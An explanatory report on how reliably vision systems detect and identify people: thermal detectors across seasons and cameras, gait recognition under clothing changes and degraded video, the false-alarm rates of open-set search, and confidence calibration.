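If a person is 3 K warmer than the wall behind them and the whole scene spans 20 K, the person appears 38 levels brighter than the wall. If a lorry with a hot exhaust then drives into view and stretches the range to 120 K, the difference falls to 6 levels, although neither the person nor the wall has changed temperature. Most real cameras use more complicated conversions, but a person's brightness still depends on what else is in the picture.

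Gain control can also help. In FLIR ADAS, 74% of people differed from their surroundings by at least 20 brightness levels, even though the temperature differences were small. But a sudden adjustment can make a detector miss an object. In one of Lenhard and colleagues' sequences, the detector stopped detecting a drone when the contrast of the whole image jumped, and it missed the drone in the following frames too, although the drone was still visible.

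Differences between cameras have a similar effect. Lenhard and colleagues had recordings of the same flights from two thermal cameras, and trained one detector on each camera's images. On images from the first camera, the detector trained on the second scored 0.61 and the one trained on the first scored 0.63, using a version of mAP with a looser overlap rule. On images from the second camera, the detector trained on the first scored 0.46 and the one trained on the second scored 0.69. The cameras stood in different places and had different fields of view, so processing is only part of the explanation. Still, a buyer who replaces a thermal camera with another model should test the detector again.

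### Students in the bush

A drone trial in Tanzania shows how much the time of day can matter when software relies almost entirely on heat. Burke, Rashman and colleagues (2018), who wanted to find poachers, describe the trial in *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data*. In March 2017 they had students stand or sit in open woodland and flew a thermal camera over them at heights of 70 and 100 metres.

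Their software was a set of simple rules, not a trained network. It kept the hottest 1% of pixels, discarded those that did not stand out from their neighbours, and reported any remaining patch 20 to 50 centimetres across. The results from 70 metres, added up by time of day, were:

| Time | Flights | People present | People found | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 7:30 | 2 | 33 | 28 (85%) | 46 |
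| About 16:00 | 1 | 23 | 3 (13%) | 187 |
| About 19:00 | 4 | 62 | 29 (47%) | 569 |

In the morning, most of the software's detections were people. In the afternoon, it made 187 detections but found only three people. The false detections came from ground, rocks and tree branches that had warmed in the sun or reflected heat. Some were double counts, because the software lost track of objects when the drone jerked. Rocks stay warm for hours after sunset, which helps explain why the share of people found in the evening ranged from 28% to 67%.

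Seven flights are too few to establish how detection depends on the time of day. Burke and colleagues did not record the weather, and the students hid in different places each time, sometimes under trees. Flying at 100 metres made little difference. But the direction of the result fits the physics, and the gap between 13% and 85% is large.

The rules also had a built-in weakness, because they could only find people who were among the hottest things in view. If the ground is warmer than a person, the first rule discards that person before the software considers shape. A trained detector can do better. People who looked at the footage could tell most of the false detections from students, but they too missed some of the students.

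Animals are another source of error because a goat may be as warm as a person. Close up, its shape distinguishes it from a person. From 70 metres, each camera pixel covered about 9 centimetres of ground, so a person seen from above was only two to six pixels across and had little visible shape. The trial did not measure how often the software mistook animals for people.

### From February to August

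Research on how seasons affect trained detectors began with the Long-term Thermal Drift (LTD) study by Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues (2021), in *Seasons in Drift*. They mounted a thermal camera above the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark, and collected 298 hours of video over eight months between May 2020 and May 2021. The camera never moved, so the buildings and viewing angle stayed the same while the weather and the people changed.

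They trained two detectors on February images, when the average temperature was −0.5 °C, and tested them on January (also −0.5 °C), April (4.5 °C) and August (16.9 °C). There were three training sets of 100 images each, taken from the coldest day of February, from the week that began with it, and from the whole month. The scores are mAP50 for people:

| Detector | Training images | January | April | August |
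|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | one day | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| YOLOv5 | one week | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| YOLOv5 | whole month | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Faster R-CNN | one day | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Faster R-CNN | one week | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Faster R-CNN | whole month | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

When trained on images from the whole month, YOLOv5 scored 39% lower in April than in January, and Faster R-CNN scored 60% lower. Each test set has only 100 images, so differences of a few hundredths may be chance, but a drop of 0.3 is too large to dismiss.

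Both detectors that Nikolov and colleagues tested scored highest in all three test months when trained on images from a single day. This contradicts their conclusion that sampling from a week or a month instead made all their models better and more stable. The conclusion does fit some of the other models they tested, which reconstruct images instead of finding people. For detectors, the safest reading is that spreading 100 images over a longer part of February made little difference, perhaps because the whole month was cold.

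The cause of the drop is less clear. April was only 5 degrees warmer than February, so if warmth were the only cause, April's results should have been much closer to January's than to August's, but they were not. April was also the wettest month, though the study found no significant link between rain and the detectors' results. In individual images, temperature and humidity had the strongest links with detection, but the correlations were modest. They were both 0.26 for YOLOv5, and 0.35 and 0.46 for Faster R-CNN. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation between images. People also dress and behave differently in spring, and the study could not separate those effects from the weather's.

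The results come from one camera in one place, and the detectors saw the test background during training. A detector used in another harbour as well as another season would probably do worse.

### Larger tests of the same problem

For a 2022 competition, Johansen and colleagues extended the annotations to 1,689 two-minute clips and four classes: people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles. Entrants trained detectors on a day, a week or a month of February footage, and the organisers tested the detectors on eight other months. The scores below are averages over several overlap requirements, so they are not comparable with the mAP50 scores above.

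| Test month | Baseline, trained on a day | Baseline, trained on a month | Winner, trained on a day | Winner, trained on a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| March | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| April | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| May | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| June | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| July | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| August | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
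| September | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

A longer training period did help in this competition, but it also meant more images, so the results do not show whether the longer period or the extra images made the difference. The runner-up used only a week of footage even where a month was available, because using more had not improved the results.

Better methods reduced the seasonal loss but did not remove it. Between January and July, the score of the baseline trained on one month of data fell by 53%, and the winning entry's score fell by 38%. The winning team averaged the weights of several trained networks. It also linked boxes across neighbouring frames, which raised the scores of weak but persistent detections.

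The winner did best in September, which does not fit a simple explanation based on temperature. The scoring may be part of the reason. People make up 85% of the annotated objects but count for only a quarter of the average score, so a few motorcycles can change a month's score considerably.

Scores also rose with humidity, which seems odd if moist air absorbs heat radiation. Johansen and colleagues suggest that humid days tend to be overcast, which makes the scene more uniform. Humid days in Aalborg also tend to be cold, like the days in the training set. Over the distances in this scene, the moisture itself probably affected scores less than the accompanying weather did.

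The current version of the dataset, *LTDv2* (Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues, 2025), has more than a million images from nine months, with almost seven million annotations and records of temperature, humidity and solar radiation. Fourteen teams submitted final results to a challenge based on it at WACV 2026, a computer vision conference. *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (Johansen, Parola and colleagues, 2026) reports that some failures still depended on the month. Badly placed boxes and wrong classes were among the main sources of error.

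### Training across temperatures

The most direct remedy is to train on images from more of the year. Nikolov and colleagues tried a small version of this. They monitored the weather and the errors of an image-reconstruction network to find the point at which new images began to look unlike February, which turned out to be 5 March. They then added 100 images from the following week to the 100 from February:

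| Detector | Training images | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | February | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| YOLOv5 | February and a week of March | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Faster R-CNN | February | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Faster R-CNN | February and a week of March | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Adding 100 March images raised the April score by 0.18, which justifies a few hours of annotation. But it also doubled the size of the training set, which may explain some of the gain. The January score rose too, although January resembles February more than March. Adding 100 more February images instead would have shown how much of the improvement was due to the new season. Even with the March images, YOLOv5 scored 30% lower in August than in January.

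In 2024, Okuda, Yoshida and Fujino studied how air temperature affects a detector that combines visible and thermal images, using hot, intermediate and cold subsets of data. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, a detector trained on one subset did worse on the others, and training on a mixture recovered the accuracy. This supports collecting images across the whole temperature range instead of more images from the same conditions, and it agrees with what Hasan and colleagues found for cities.

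Another approach is to build a detector from several sub-networks and choose which ones to use based on each image's appearance. Aakerberg, Nasrollahi and Moeslund (2026), in *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection via Appearance-Guided Mixture of Experts*, report that this gave the highest peak accuracy on LTDv2 and a more consistent ranking from month to month than enlarging a single network. The ranking only compares the detector with its competitors, so it could stay consistent even if all of them became less accurate in July.

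Zhang and colleagues tested whether real temperatures help a detector more than adjusted brightness does. They fed the measured contrast of each candidate box into a YOLOv8 detector, with ten training runs per version. The mAP50 was 0.485 with contrast in degrees and 0.463 with contrast in brightness levels, so the temperatures did carry extra information. But random numbers with the same spread gave 0.519, so the improvement did not come mainly from information about how warm people are. The detector found about 38% of people in every version.

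### Averaging two sets of weights

Thermal datasets are small compared with collections of ordinary photographs, so developers usually start with a detector trained on visible images and train it further on thermal ones. This fine-tuning improves accuracy on thermal images like those in the training set, but it can make the detector less reliable on other thermal images, because the network loses some of what it learned from the larger and more varied collection.

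Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2026), in *WiSE-OD*, try to keep both by averaging the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning. In general form,

new weight = (1 − a) × weight before + a × weight after

with a between 0 and 1. If a weight was 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.6 after, and a is 0.5, the new weight is 0.4. The result is a single network of the same size, so it needs no extra training and runs at the same speed. Averaging works only if the two networks are similar enough for the points between them to make sense, which is often true when one started from the other.

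To test the method, Medeiros and colleagues created LLVIP-C and FLIR-C by applying artificial damage to two thermal datasets, following the approach of ImageNet-C. They report better results across four detectors, and on M3FD, a separate set of real images. The method is worth trying because it requires so few extra resources. But noise and blur don't reproduce the effect of a warm pavement, and a gain on damaged images does not show that a detector trained in February will work in July. Testing the averaged networks month by month on LTDv2 would show whether they work across seasons.

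### Adding a visible camera

Visible and thermal cameras tend to fail in different conditions, so each can compensate for the other. *Visible-Thermal Multiple Object Tracking* (2024) shows scenes in which glare or darkness ruins the visible image but not the thermal one, and others in which the thermal image has low contrast but the visible one is clear. Johansen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which using both cameras for surveillance worked better than using either alone, but add that most real installations have only one sensor.

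Suppose that at night a visible-light detector misses 40% of people, a thermal detector misses 30%, and their misses are independent. A system that reports a person when either detector does will miss 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. If it requires both to agree, it will miss 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58%, but make fewer false detections.

| | Either detector is enough | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Both cameras working | 12% missed | 58% missed |
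| Visible camera fails | 30% missed | 100% missed |
| Thermal camera fails | 40% missed | 100% missed |

It is optimistic to assume that the two detectors' misses are independent. Someone who is far away or half hidden behind a car is hard to find with either camera, and on a warm night a person may be both dark and close to the temperature of the road. If the visible detector also misses everyone the thermal one misses, the second camera does not improve on 30%.

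Most research systems merge the features from both cameras inside one network, rather than combining two finished lists of boxes. The network can then use a faint outline in one image to support a faint outline in the other. But because it was trained on both images together, a camera that fails and delivers a black image may produce merged features unlike any in training, and the system can do worse than a detector built for the remaining camera alone. *InfraNet* addresses this weakness with a network that works mainly from the thermal image. The network uses visible images as guidance during training, and afterwards it can run with both cameras or with only the thermal one.

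The visible and thermal images also have to line up for a network to combine them correctly. In FLIR ADAS, the two cameras do not take their pictures at the same moment. When the car turns, a delay of even a thirtieth of a second can shift a pedestrian by more than half their width, so the network may combine the person in one image with the background in the other.

A developer can check for these problems by testing the system with both cameras, with each one blanked out in turn, and with one image slightly shifted, then comparing the results with those of single-camera detectors. Blanking out one camera at random during training is an easy way to prepare the network for a camera failure, but it cannot help at night if only the thermal camera is working and the road is as warm as the person.

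## How reliably does gait identify a person under changed conditions?

Gait recognition tries to identify people by the way they walk. It can work from distances where a face is only a few pixels wide, and it doesn't need the person's cooperation. But a gait system can't identify anyone its person detector misses, and each step after detection adds errors. The best systems now identify the right person in about nine out of ten benchmark videos, even after a complete change of clothes. Searching a street is harder than these benchmarks because most passers-by are not on the system's list of known people.

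### From video to a name

A person detector first draws a box around the walker in each frame of a video, and a tracker links the boxes. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, a system for identifying people from up to a kilometre away. Its main detector sometimes labelled traffic cones as people, so FarSight keeps a box only if another detector also finds a body there. If the tracker swaps two people who cross paths, the later steps analyse a mixture of two walks.

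Most gait systems then reduce each frame to a silhouette, a small image, often 64 pixels high, in which the person is white and everything else is black. Others estimate a skeleton, typically of 17 joints. A neural network turns the sequence into a signature, a list of numbers that should be similar for two videos of the same person. The system compares this signature with those of the people enrolled in its gallery, usually by the distance

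d = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + …)

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the numbers in the new signature and b₁, b₂ and so on are those in a stored one. Rank-1 accuracy, the usual benchmark score, is the share of test videos for which the closest gallery entry belongs to the right person.

Suppose a new video of Anna is at a distance of 0.4 from her stored gait signature and 0.6 from Ben's. The system matches the video to Anna because her signature is closer. If a long coat raises the distance from her own signature to 0.8 while the distance from Ben's stays at 0.6, the system mistakenly matches it to Ben.

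### A poor silhouette and a coat

A coat changes the silhouette directly, by hiding the legs and widening the body. It can also make the silhouette harder to extract, for instance if the coat is the same colour as the wall. Sayera, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *RobustGait*, a benchmark study presented at the WACV 2026 conference, measured how much the extraction software matters. They used CASIA-B, an indoor collection of 124 people who walk normally, with a bag and in a coat. These are the rank-1 accuracies of DeepGaitV2, a widely used silhouette system:

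| Source of the silhouettes | Normal | Bag | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 97.3% | 93.8% | 78.5% |
| M2FP | 97.8% | 93.9% | 75.4% |
| SCHP | 95.0% | 89.8% | 74.6% |
| Grounded SAM | 94.0% | 87.3% | 69.5% |
| CDGNet | 88.8% | 74.6% | 48.2% |

When silhouettes extracted by CDGNet replace the original ones, accuracy drops by 8.5 percentage points for normal walking and by 30 points for people in coats. Testing the extractor only on people in ordinary clothes would therefore greatly understate the loss for people in coats.

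Sayera and colleagues also trained DeepGaitV2 on silhouettes from one extractor and tested it on silhouettes that another extractor produced from the same dataset. Accuracy fell clearly, presumably because the network had learned details specific to the first extractor, such as how it treats the gap between the legs. An operator who updates the extraction software should therefore retest the whole system, and may have to recompute the gallery.

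### Changing clothes and bags

CASIA-B dates from 2006 and has only one kind of clothing change. CCPG, a newer collection of 200 people filmed indoors and outdoors, includes changes of the top, the trousers, the whole outfit or just the bag. The table combines results from Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary-Guided Gait Recognition*, from *MHRGait* (2026) and from *Identity World Model* (2026):

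| System | CASIA-B, normal | CASIA-B, bag | CASIA-B, coat | CCPG, bag change | CCPG, outfit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaitSet (2019) | 95.0% | 87.2% | 70.4% | 68.5% | 60.2% |
| GaitBase (2023) | 97.6% | 94.0% | 77.4% | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| Origins (2025) | 99.3% | 97.4% | 90.3% | 93.6% | 84.3% |
| BiggerGait (2025) | – | – | – | 97.5% | 89.8% |
| MHRGait++ (2026) | 98.7% | 95.6% | 89.4% | 93.6% | 87.1% |

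In seven years, the error rate of gait recognition has fallen from about 30% to 10% for people in coats on CASIA-B, and from 40% to 10% after a change of outfit on CCPG. But BiggerGait still makes four times as many errors after a change of outfit as after a change of bag.

All these systems were trained on other people from the same collection, with the same cameras and the same kinds of clothing change. The scores therefore show how well a system recognizes people after a clothing change, such as adding a coat, when its training included that kind of change.

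### From the laboratory to the street

Gait3D contains 4,000 people filmed by 39 surveillance cameras, and GREW contains about 26,000 people in unconstrained videos. Huang and colleagues list rank-1 accuracies for the same methods on these collections and on CASIA-B:

| System | CASIA-B, average | Gait3D | GREW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GaitSet (2019) | 84.2% | 36.7% | 46.3% |
| GaitGL (2021) | 91.8% | 29.7% | 47.3% |
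| GaitTR (2023), skeletons | 90.2% | 7.2% | 48.6% |
| GaitBase (2023) | 89.8% | 64.6% | 60.1% |
| DeepGaitV2 (2025) | 89.6% | 74.4% | 77.7% |
| α-Gait, by Huang and colleagues | 94.8% | 76.3% | 81.2% |

The indoor scores predicted the outdoor ones poorly. GaitGL beats DeepGaitV2 on CASIA-B but identifies fewer than half as many people on Gait3D. GaitTR did well indoors because it uses skeletons, which leave out clothing, but it depends on accurate joint positions, which are hard to estimate from surveillance footage.

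Part of the gap comes from the size of the test. The usual CASIA-B test involves 50 people, compared with 1,000 for Gait3D and 6,000 for GREW, and enrolling more people makes it more likely that the closest match is the wrong person. But most of these systems score higher on GREW than on Gait3D, even though GREW has more people, so the quality of the footage must matter too.

Accuracy from silhouettes alone seems to be approaching a limit. *Learning Geometric Invariance for Gait Recognition* (2026) reports 76.7% on Gait3D and 81.0% on GREW, almost the same as α-Gait, and Huang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to errors in extracting silhouettes. Systems that add other information do better. *DPAGait* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 85.4% on Gait3D for a system that also labels body parts, and 85.8% on GREW for one that adds a skeleton.

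Even these outdoor scores barely measure the effect of clothing because, as *BarbieGait* (2026) notes, people in Gait3D and GREW rarely change their clothes. This limitation showed when Lin and colleagues trained their system on Gait3D and tested it on CCPG without adaptation. It correctly identified 83.8% of people after a change of bag but only 15.0% after a change of outfit.

Their other tests across collections also show large losses in accuracy. The system scores 81.6% on Gait3D when trained on Gait3D itself, but 26.3% when trained on SUSTech1K, an outdoor collection of 1,050 people, and 28.8% when trained on CCPG. On SUSTech1K, its accuracy falls from 85.6% to 47.3% or 31.4%, depending on which other collection it trained on. A buyer who installs a gait system at a new site without retraining it should expect losses closer in size to these than to the differences between rival systems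 on one benchmark.

### Damaging the video instead of the silhouette

Earlier robustness tests often flipped, rotated or partly erased finished silhouettes. Sayera and colleagues instead damaged the video before extracting the silhouettes. Noise in a video can make the extractor omit an arm or include part of the wall in the silhouette, and erasing a random rectangle doesn't reproduce such errors.

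They used 15 kinds of damage, each at five strengths. These include sensor noise and blur, simulated weather, missing or repeated frames, and objects pasted in front of the walker. They applied them to CASIA-B, CCPG and SUSTech1K and tested six systems: GaitSet, GaitPart, GaitGL, GaitBase, DeepGaitV2 and SwinGait, which adds a transformer. In the main tests the gallery videos stayed clean. DeepGaitV2, with an average accuracy of 86.5% on undamaged CASIA-B videos, scored as follows:

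| Damage | Mildest | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Low light" | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| Snow | 72.1% | 66.5% | 72.1% |
| Objects in front | 73.5% | 54.6% | 14.9% |
| Lower frame rate | 84.4% | 48.0% | 25.2% |
| Rain | 83.4% | 25.2% | 2.3% |
| Fog | 47.3% | 23.1% | 2.8% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 66.5% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Random pixel noise | 72.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |

With 50 people in the test, guessing gives 2%, so strong fog, rain, blur or noise leaves nothing useful.

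Sayera and colleagues conclude that noise and blur reduce accuracy most and that changes in weather and light reduce it least. The first claim is well supported on CASIA-B, but the second depends on the low-light test, which darkens the edges of the frame and leaves the centre bright. Averaged over all strengths, DeepGaitV2 keeps 62% of its accuracy under the four kinds of weather and light. Without the low-light test it keeps 50%, which is less than with objects in front (57%) or disrupted frames (62%). Real darkness reduces accuracy much more than the simulation does. On SUSTech1K, *MHRGait* lists DeepGaitV2's accuracy as 87.4% in normal walking and 28.8% at night.

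The damage also varies between datasets, so a single ranking of hazards for gait recognition would be premature. The strongest fog, which ruined recognition on CASIA-B, lowered DeepGaitV2's accuracy on SUSTech1K only from 75.9% to 69.2%, while the mildest pixel noise cut it to 7.3%. On CCPG, out-of-focus blur left accuracy at about 31% at every strength, and four kinds of pixel noise lowered it to between 31% and 32% at their strongest. These accuracies are far above chance, which may mean that part of the test footage was not corrupted.

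The study ranks SwinGait as the most robust system because its accuracy falls by the fewest percentage points, but it also starts lower, at 75.4% on CASIA-B. Noise, weather and obstructions reduce the accuracy of SwinGait and DeepGaitV2 by almost the same proportion. SwinGait has a clear advantage only when frames are missing, repeated or zoomed. In those cases it keeps 75% of its accuracy on undamaged input, compared with 62% for DeepGaitV2.

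Sayera and colleagues then damaged the gallery (enrolment) videos as well. Under simulated weather and light, DeepGaitV2 kept only 37% of its accuracy, down from 62% when the gallery was clean. Good enrolment footage is therefore worth some effort, even if the street cameras are poor.

### Training on damaged video

An obvious remedy is to include damaged videos in the training set. Sayera and colleagues trained with five kinds of damage and tested on the other ten, so the system could not simply memorise the kinds in the test. The results for DeepGaitV2 on CASIA-B were:

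| Share of damaged training videos | Clean test, normal | Clean test, coat | Damaged test, normal | Damaged test, coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 75.0% | 69.7% | 45.6% |
| 20% | 94.4% | 69.7% | 75.1% | 46.8% |
| 50% | 91.4% | 64.0% | 75.3% | 44.4% |
| 80% | 91.0% | 61.5% | 74.4% | 42.2% |

Including a small share of damaged videos in training gives nearly all the benefit. With a 20% share, the loss on clean videos is slight for normal walking but more than five points for people in coats, so the study's description of the loss as slight doesn't hold for them. With a share of 50% or more, identification of people in coats gets worse even on the damaged videos that the training was supposed to help with, which a developer who looked only at normal walking would miss.

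Distillation reduces the accuracy lost on clean videos when a model is trained on damaged ones. A fixed "teacher" network processes the clean video, and a "student" network learns to produce a similar signature from the damaged version. With SwinGait, ordinary noise training raised accuracy on damaged videos of normal walking from 66.4% to 76.3%, but lowered accuracy on clean videos of people in coats from 62.1% to 46.1%. Distillation reached 71.3% on the damaged videos and 57.0% on the clean ones. It did not improve accuracy on damaged videos of people in coats, which stayed at 38.3%.

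The study checked performance on real footage with MEVID, which shows 158 people in 598 outfits across 33 cameras. A system trained on clean CASIA-B videos ranked the right person first 6.3% of the time. Noise training and distillation both raised this to 9.2%, a sizeable relative gain that still left the system wrong about nine times out of ten. GaitBase reached 22.5% after training on MEVID, so footage from the target setting helped more than artificially degraded footage did.

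### Colour images, body models and lidar

Since 2024, some systems have stopped relying on silhouettes alone. BigGait and its successor BiggerGait feed colour images of the walker into DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, and learn to extract a gait signature from the model's features. The gains are large on CCGR-MINI, a collection that combines many changes of clothing, load and viewpoint. *MHRGait* reports 41.6% as the best result there among silhouette-based systems, including its own, while *Identity World Model* lists 84% to 88% for three systems that use large vision models.

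Colour images also show faces, shoes and fabric, so a system may score well without relying much on gait. *On Denoising Walking Videos for Gait Recognition* (2025) warns that people's faces and shoes stay the same across videos in CASIA-B and SUSTech1K, and recommends CCPG as the main test for systems that use colour images. This is the shortcut problem again. An operator who only wants the right name may not mind if the system relies on shoes, but it may then fail to identify people who change them.

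Transfer tests give some support to the warning. *MHRGait* compares systems trained on CCPG and tested on a version of CASIA-B with improved silhouettes:

| System | Input | Normal | Bag | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGaitV2 | silhouettes | 74.6% | 67.2% | 50.2% |
| BigGait | colour images | 77.4% | 71.5% | 33.6% |
| GaitMax | colour images | 85.6% | 86.9% | 46.2% |
| MHRGait++ | silhouettes and a 3D body model | 88.3% | 79.8% | 62.5% |

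Both colour systems are more accurate than DeepGaitV2 in normal walking but less accurate when people wear coats. On SUSTech1K, though, BigGait beats DeepGaitV2 even after a change of clothes (43.7% against 27.0%), so large vision models don't always make a system more sensitive to clothing. MHRGait++ estimates the positions of the joints and hands in three dimensions, which a coat changes less than it changes the body's outline. It has the best coat result in both tests, but when trained on other data it still misidentifies the person in 37.5% of the CASIA-B coat videos, about 3.5 times as often as when trained on CASIA-B (10.6%).

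Recognizing gait from camera footage is still difficult at night. On the SUSTech1K dataset, MHRGait++ scores 93.3% in normal walking and 57.2% at night. Lin and colleagues list a night score of 63.1% for DPGait, which uses a dense set of points on the body.

Lidar can separate a person from a wall of the same colour, even in complete darkness. SUSTech1K includes lidar recordings partly for this reason, and Huang and colleagues mention lidar as a way to handle people who are partly hidden. But lidar records the surface of a coat, not the body beneath it, and fewer laser pulses hit a person who is farther away. Few operators have lidar sensors or a gallery of lidar recordings, and without such a gallery the system has to match signatures across two kinds of sensor.

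### When the person is probably not enrolled

All the rank-1 scores above come from closed-set tests, in which every person tested is also in the gallery, so the system only has to choose the closest entry. In an open-set search, such as looking for a few wanted people in a station, most passers-by are not in the gallery, and the system has to reject them. It reports no match if even the closest entry is farther away than a set threshold.

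An open-set search can miss an enrolled person or match someone who is not enrolled to a person who is. Reducing one kind of error increases the other, as with a detector's threshold. Rank-1 accuracy does not measure false matches of people who are not enrolled. *RealGait* (2022) states that the open-set hit rate equals rank-1 accuracy at a false acceptance rate of 100%. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), a study of face matching, links false matches in open-set searches to wrongful arrests.

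FarSight shows how far apart the two kinds of result can be. Liu and colleagues tested it on 424 people filmed from long distances or high angles, with galleries of about 880 people each. For clips in which the face was visible, the results were:

| | Gait, earlier version | Gait, 2025 version | Gait, face and body shape, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed set: right person among the 20 closest | 49.5% | 93.2% | 95.5% |
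| Open set: enrolled person found, with 1% false matches | 3.3% | 24.1% | 55.1% |

The 2025 version, which uses BigGait, is much better, but gait alone still misses three quarters of enrolled people if the operator allows false matches for only 1% of unenrolled people. A reader could not infer this from the 93.2% alone.

The size of the gallery matters as well. If each comparison with a stranger has a probability p of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, then a search among N enrolled people produces at least one false match with probability

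1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

*Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) uses this estimate for faces, and the same reasoning applies to gait. With p = 0.1% and 1,000 people enrolled, 63% of strangers would trigger a false match. A false match rate therefore means little unless the supplier says whether it applies to one comparison or to a search of the whole gallery.

### One enrolled person among 10,000

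Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and one of them is enrolled. The system recognises an enrolled person 90% of the time and falsely matches 1% of the others, counted per passer-by. It will produce on average 0.9 correct alarms and 9,999 × 0.01, or about 100, false ones. The chance that a given alarm is correct is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%

Now suppose that winter coats and rain lower the hit rate to 60% and raise the false match rate to 3%. The last row uses the rates that Liu and colleagues measured for gait alone:

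| Hit rate | False match rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
| 60% | 3% | 0.6 | 300 | 0.2% |
| 24.1% | 1% | 0.24 | 100 | 0.2% |

Most alarms are false because other passers-by far outnumber the people the system is looking for. Even a 100% hit rate would raise the share of correct alarms in the first row to only 1%. For half the alarms to be correct at a 90% hit rate, the system could falsely match only about one in 11,000 passers-by.

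The share would be higher if the operator had good reason to expect the enrolled person, for example at their own front door. Even in the crowd, the system in the first row narrows 10,000 people to about 101, and the person sought is among them nine times out of ten. This may be useful if someone checks each alarm by other means before acting on it.

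## Can a detector tell when an input is unlike its training data?

A detector that could recognise unfamiliar inputs could warn a driver or operator that its output might be wrong. Most methods for producing such warnings check whether the boxes a detector reports have unusual scores or features. These methods can catch some false detections, but they have little information to use when the detector misses a person, because a missed person usually has no box.

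### No box, no score

If a detector labels a deer as a person with a confidence of 0.55, software can treat the low score as a warning. But a detector that misses a pedestrian may give the same output as it would for an empty road.

In *What's in the Black Box?*, Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) traced the misses of two standard detectors to five mechanisms, each a failure of a particular component. The mechanisms differed significantly between benchmark datasets and images from robots, so a warning system designed around benchmark misses may overlook those that occur in use.

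High scores on some objects can also make it harder to tell that the detector missed another. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested whether the highest confidence score in a lidar frame could reveal that the detector had missed something in that frame. The score did worse than guessing, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, which makes a high score on at least one of them more likely.

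### Why a network can be confident about something unfamiliar

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a number, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) ÷ (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, "person" and "background", logits of 2 and 1 give a 73% probability of a person, while logits of 20 and 10 give 99.995%.

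Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network produces extreme logits for inputs far from its training data. These networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and applies a single linear formula in each. An input that moves ever farther in one direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to the distance, and the confidence approaches 100%.

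The theorem doesn't apply directly to camera images, because pixel values are bounded and so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. A more practical cause of overconfidence is that a network learns only the features that help separate the classes in its training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The network's features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily, because its training hadn't required it to tell them apart. Similarly, a person detector may label a scarecrow a person with high confidence if its training images contained no scarecrows.

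One remedy is to add an extra class for everything else. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitable extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes. This could prevent some false detections by a person detector, but the detector might also assign a person in an unfamiliar costume to the extra class.

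### Calibration and temperature scaling

Confidence scores can also be wrong on familiar inputs. The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence scores and the share of correct boxes, measures by how much. Suppose a detector reports 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are correct, and 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.6, of which 50 are correct. Then

ECE = (100 ÷ 200) × |0.70 − 0.90| + (100 ÷ 200) × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15

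Missed people do not enter the sum.

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct overconfidence. Developers divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, chosen so that the scores fit the results on labelled validation images. For a single-class detector, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a logit of 2.2. With T = 2.6, the logit becomes 0.85 and the score 0.70, the correct value in this example. The same T lowers a score of 0.6 to 0.54, while the correct value is 0.50. The ECE drops from 0.15 to about 0.02.

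Now suppose the detector is used in fog, where only 45 of every 100 boxes with a raw score of 0.9 are correct. The rescaled score is still 0.70, which is 25 percentage points too high. T corrects only for the overconfidence in the validation images, and finding a new value requires labelled foggy images. Temperature scaling also leaves a single-class detector's boxes in the same order, so it can't make the detector better at telling people from background.

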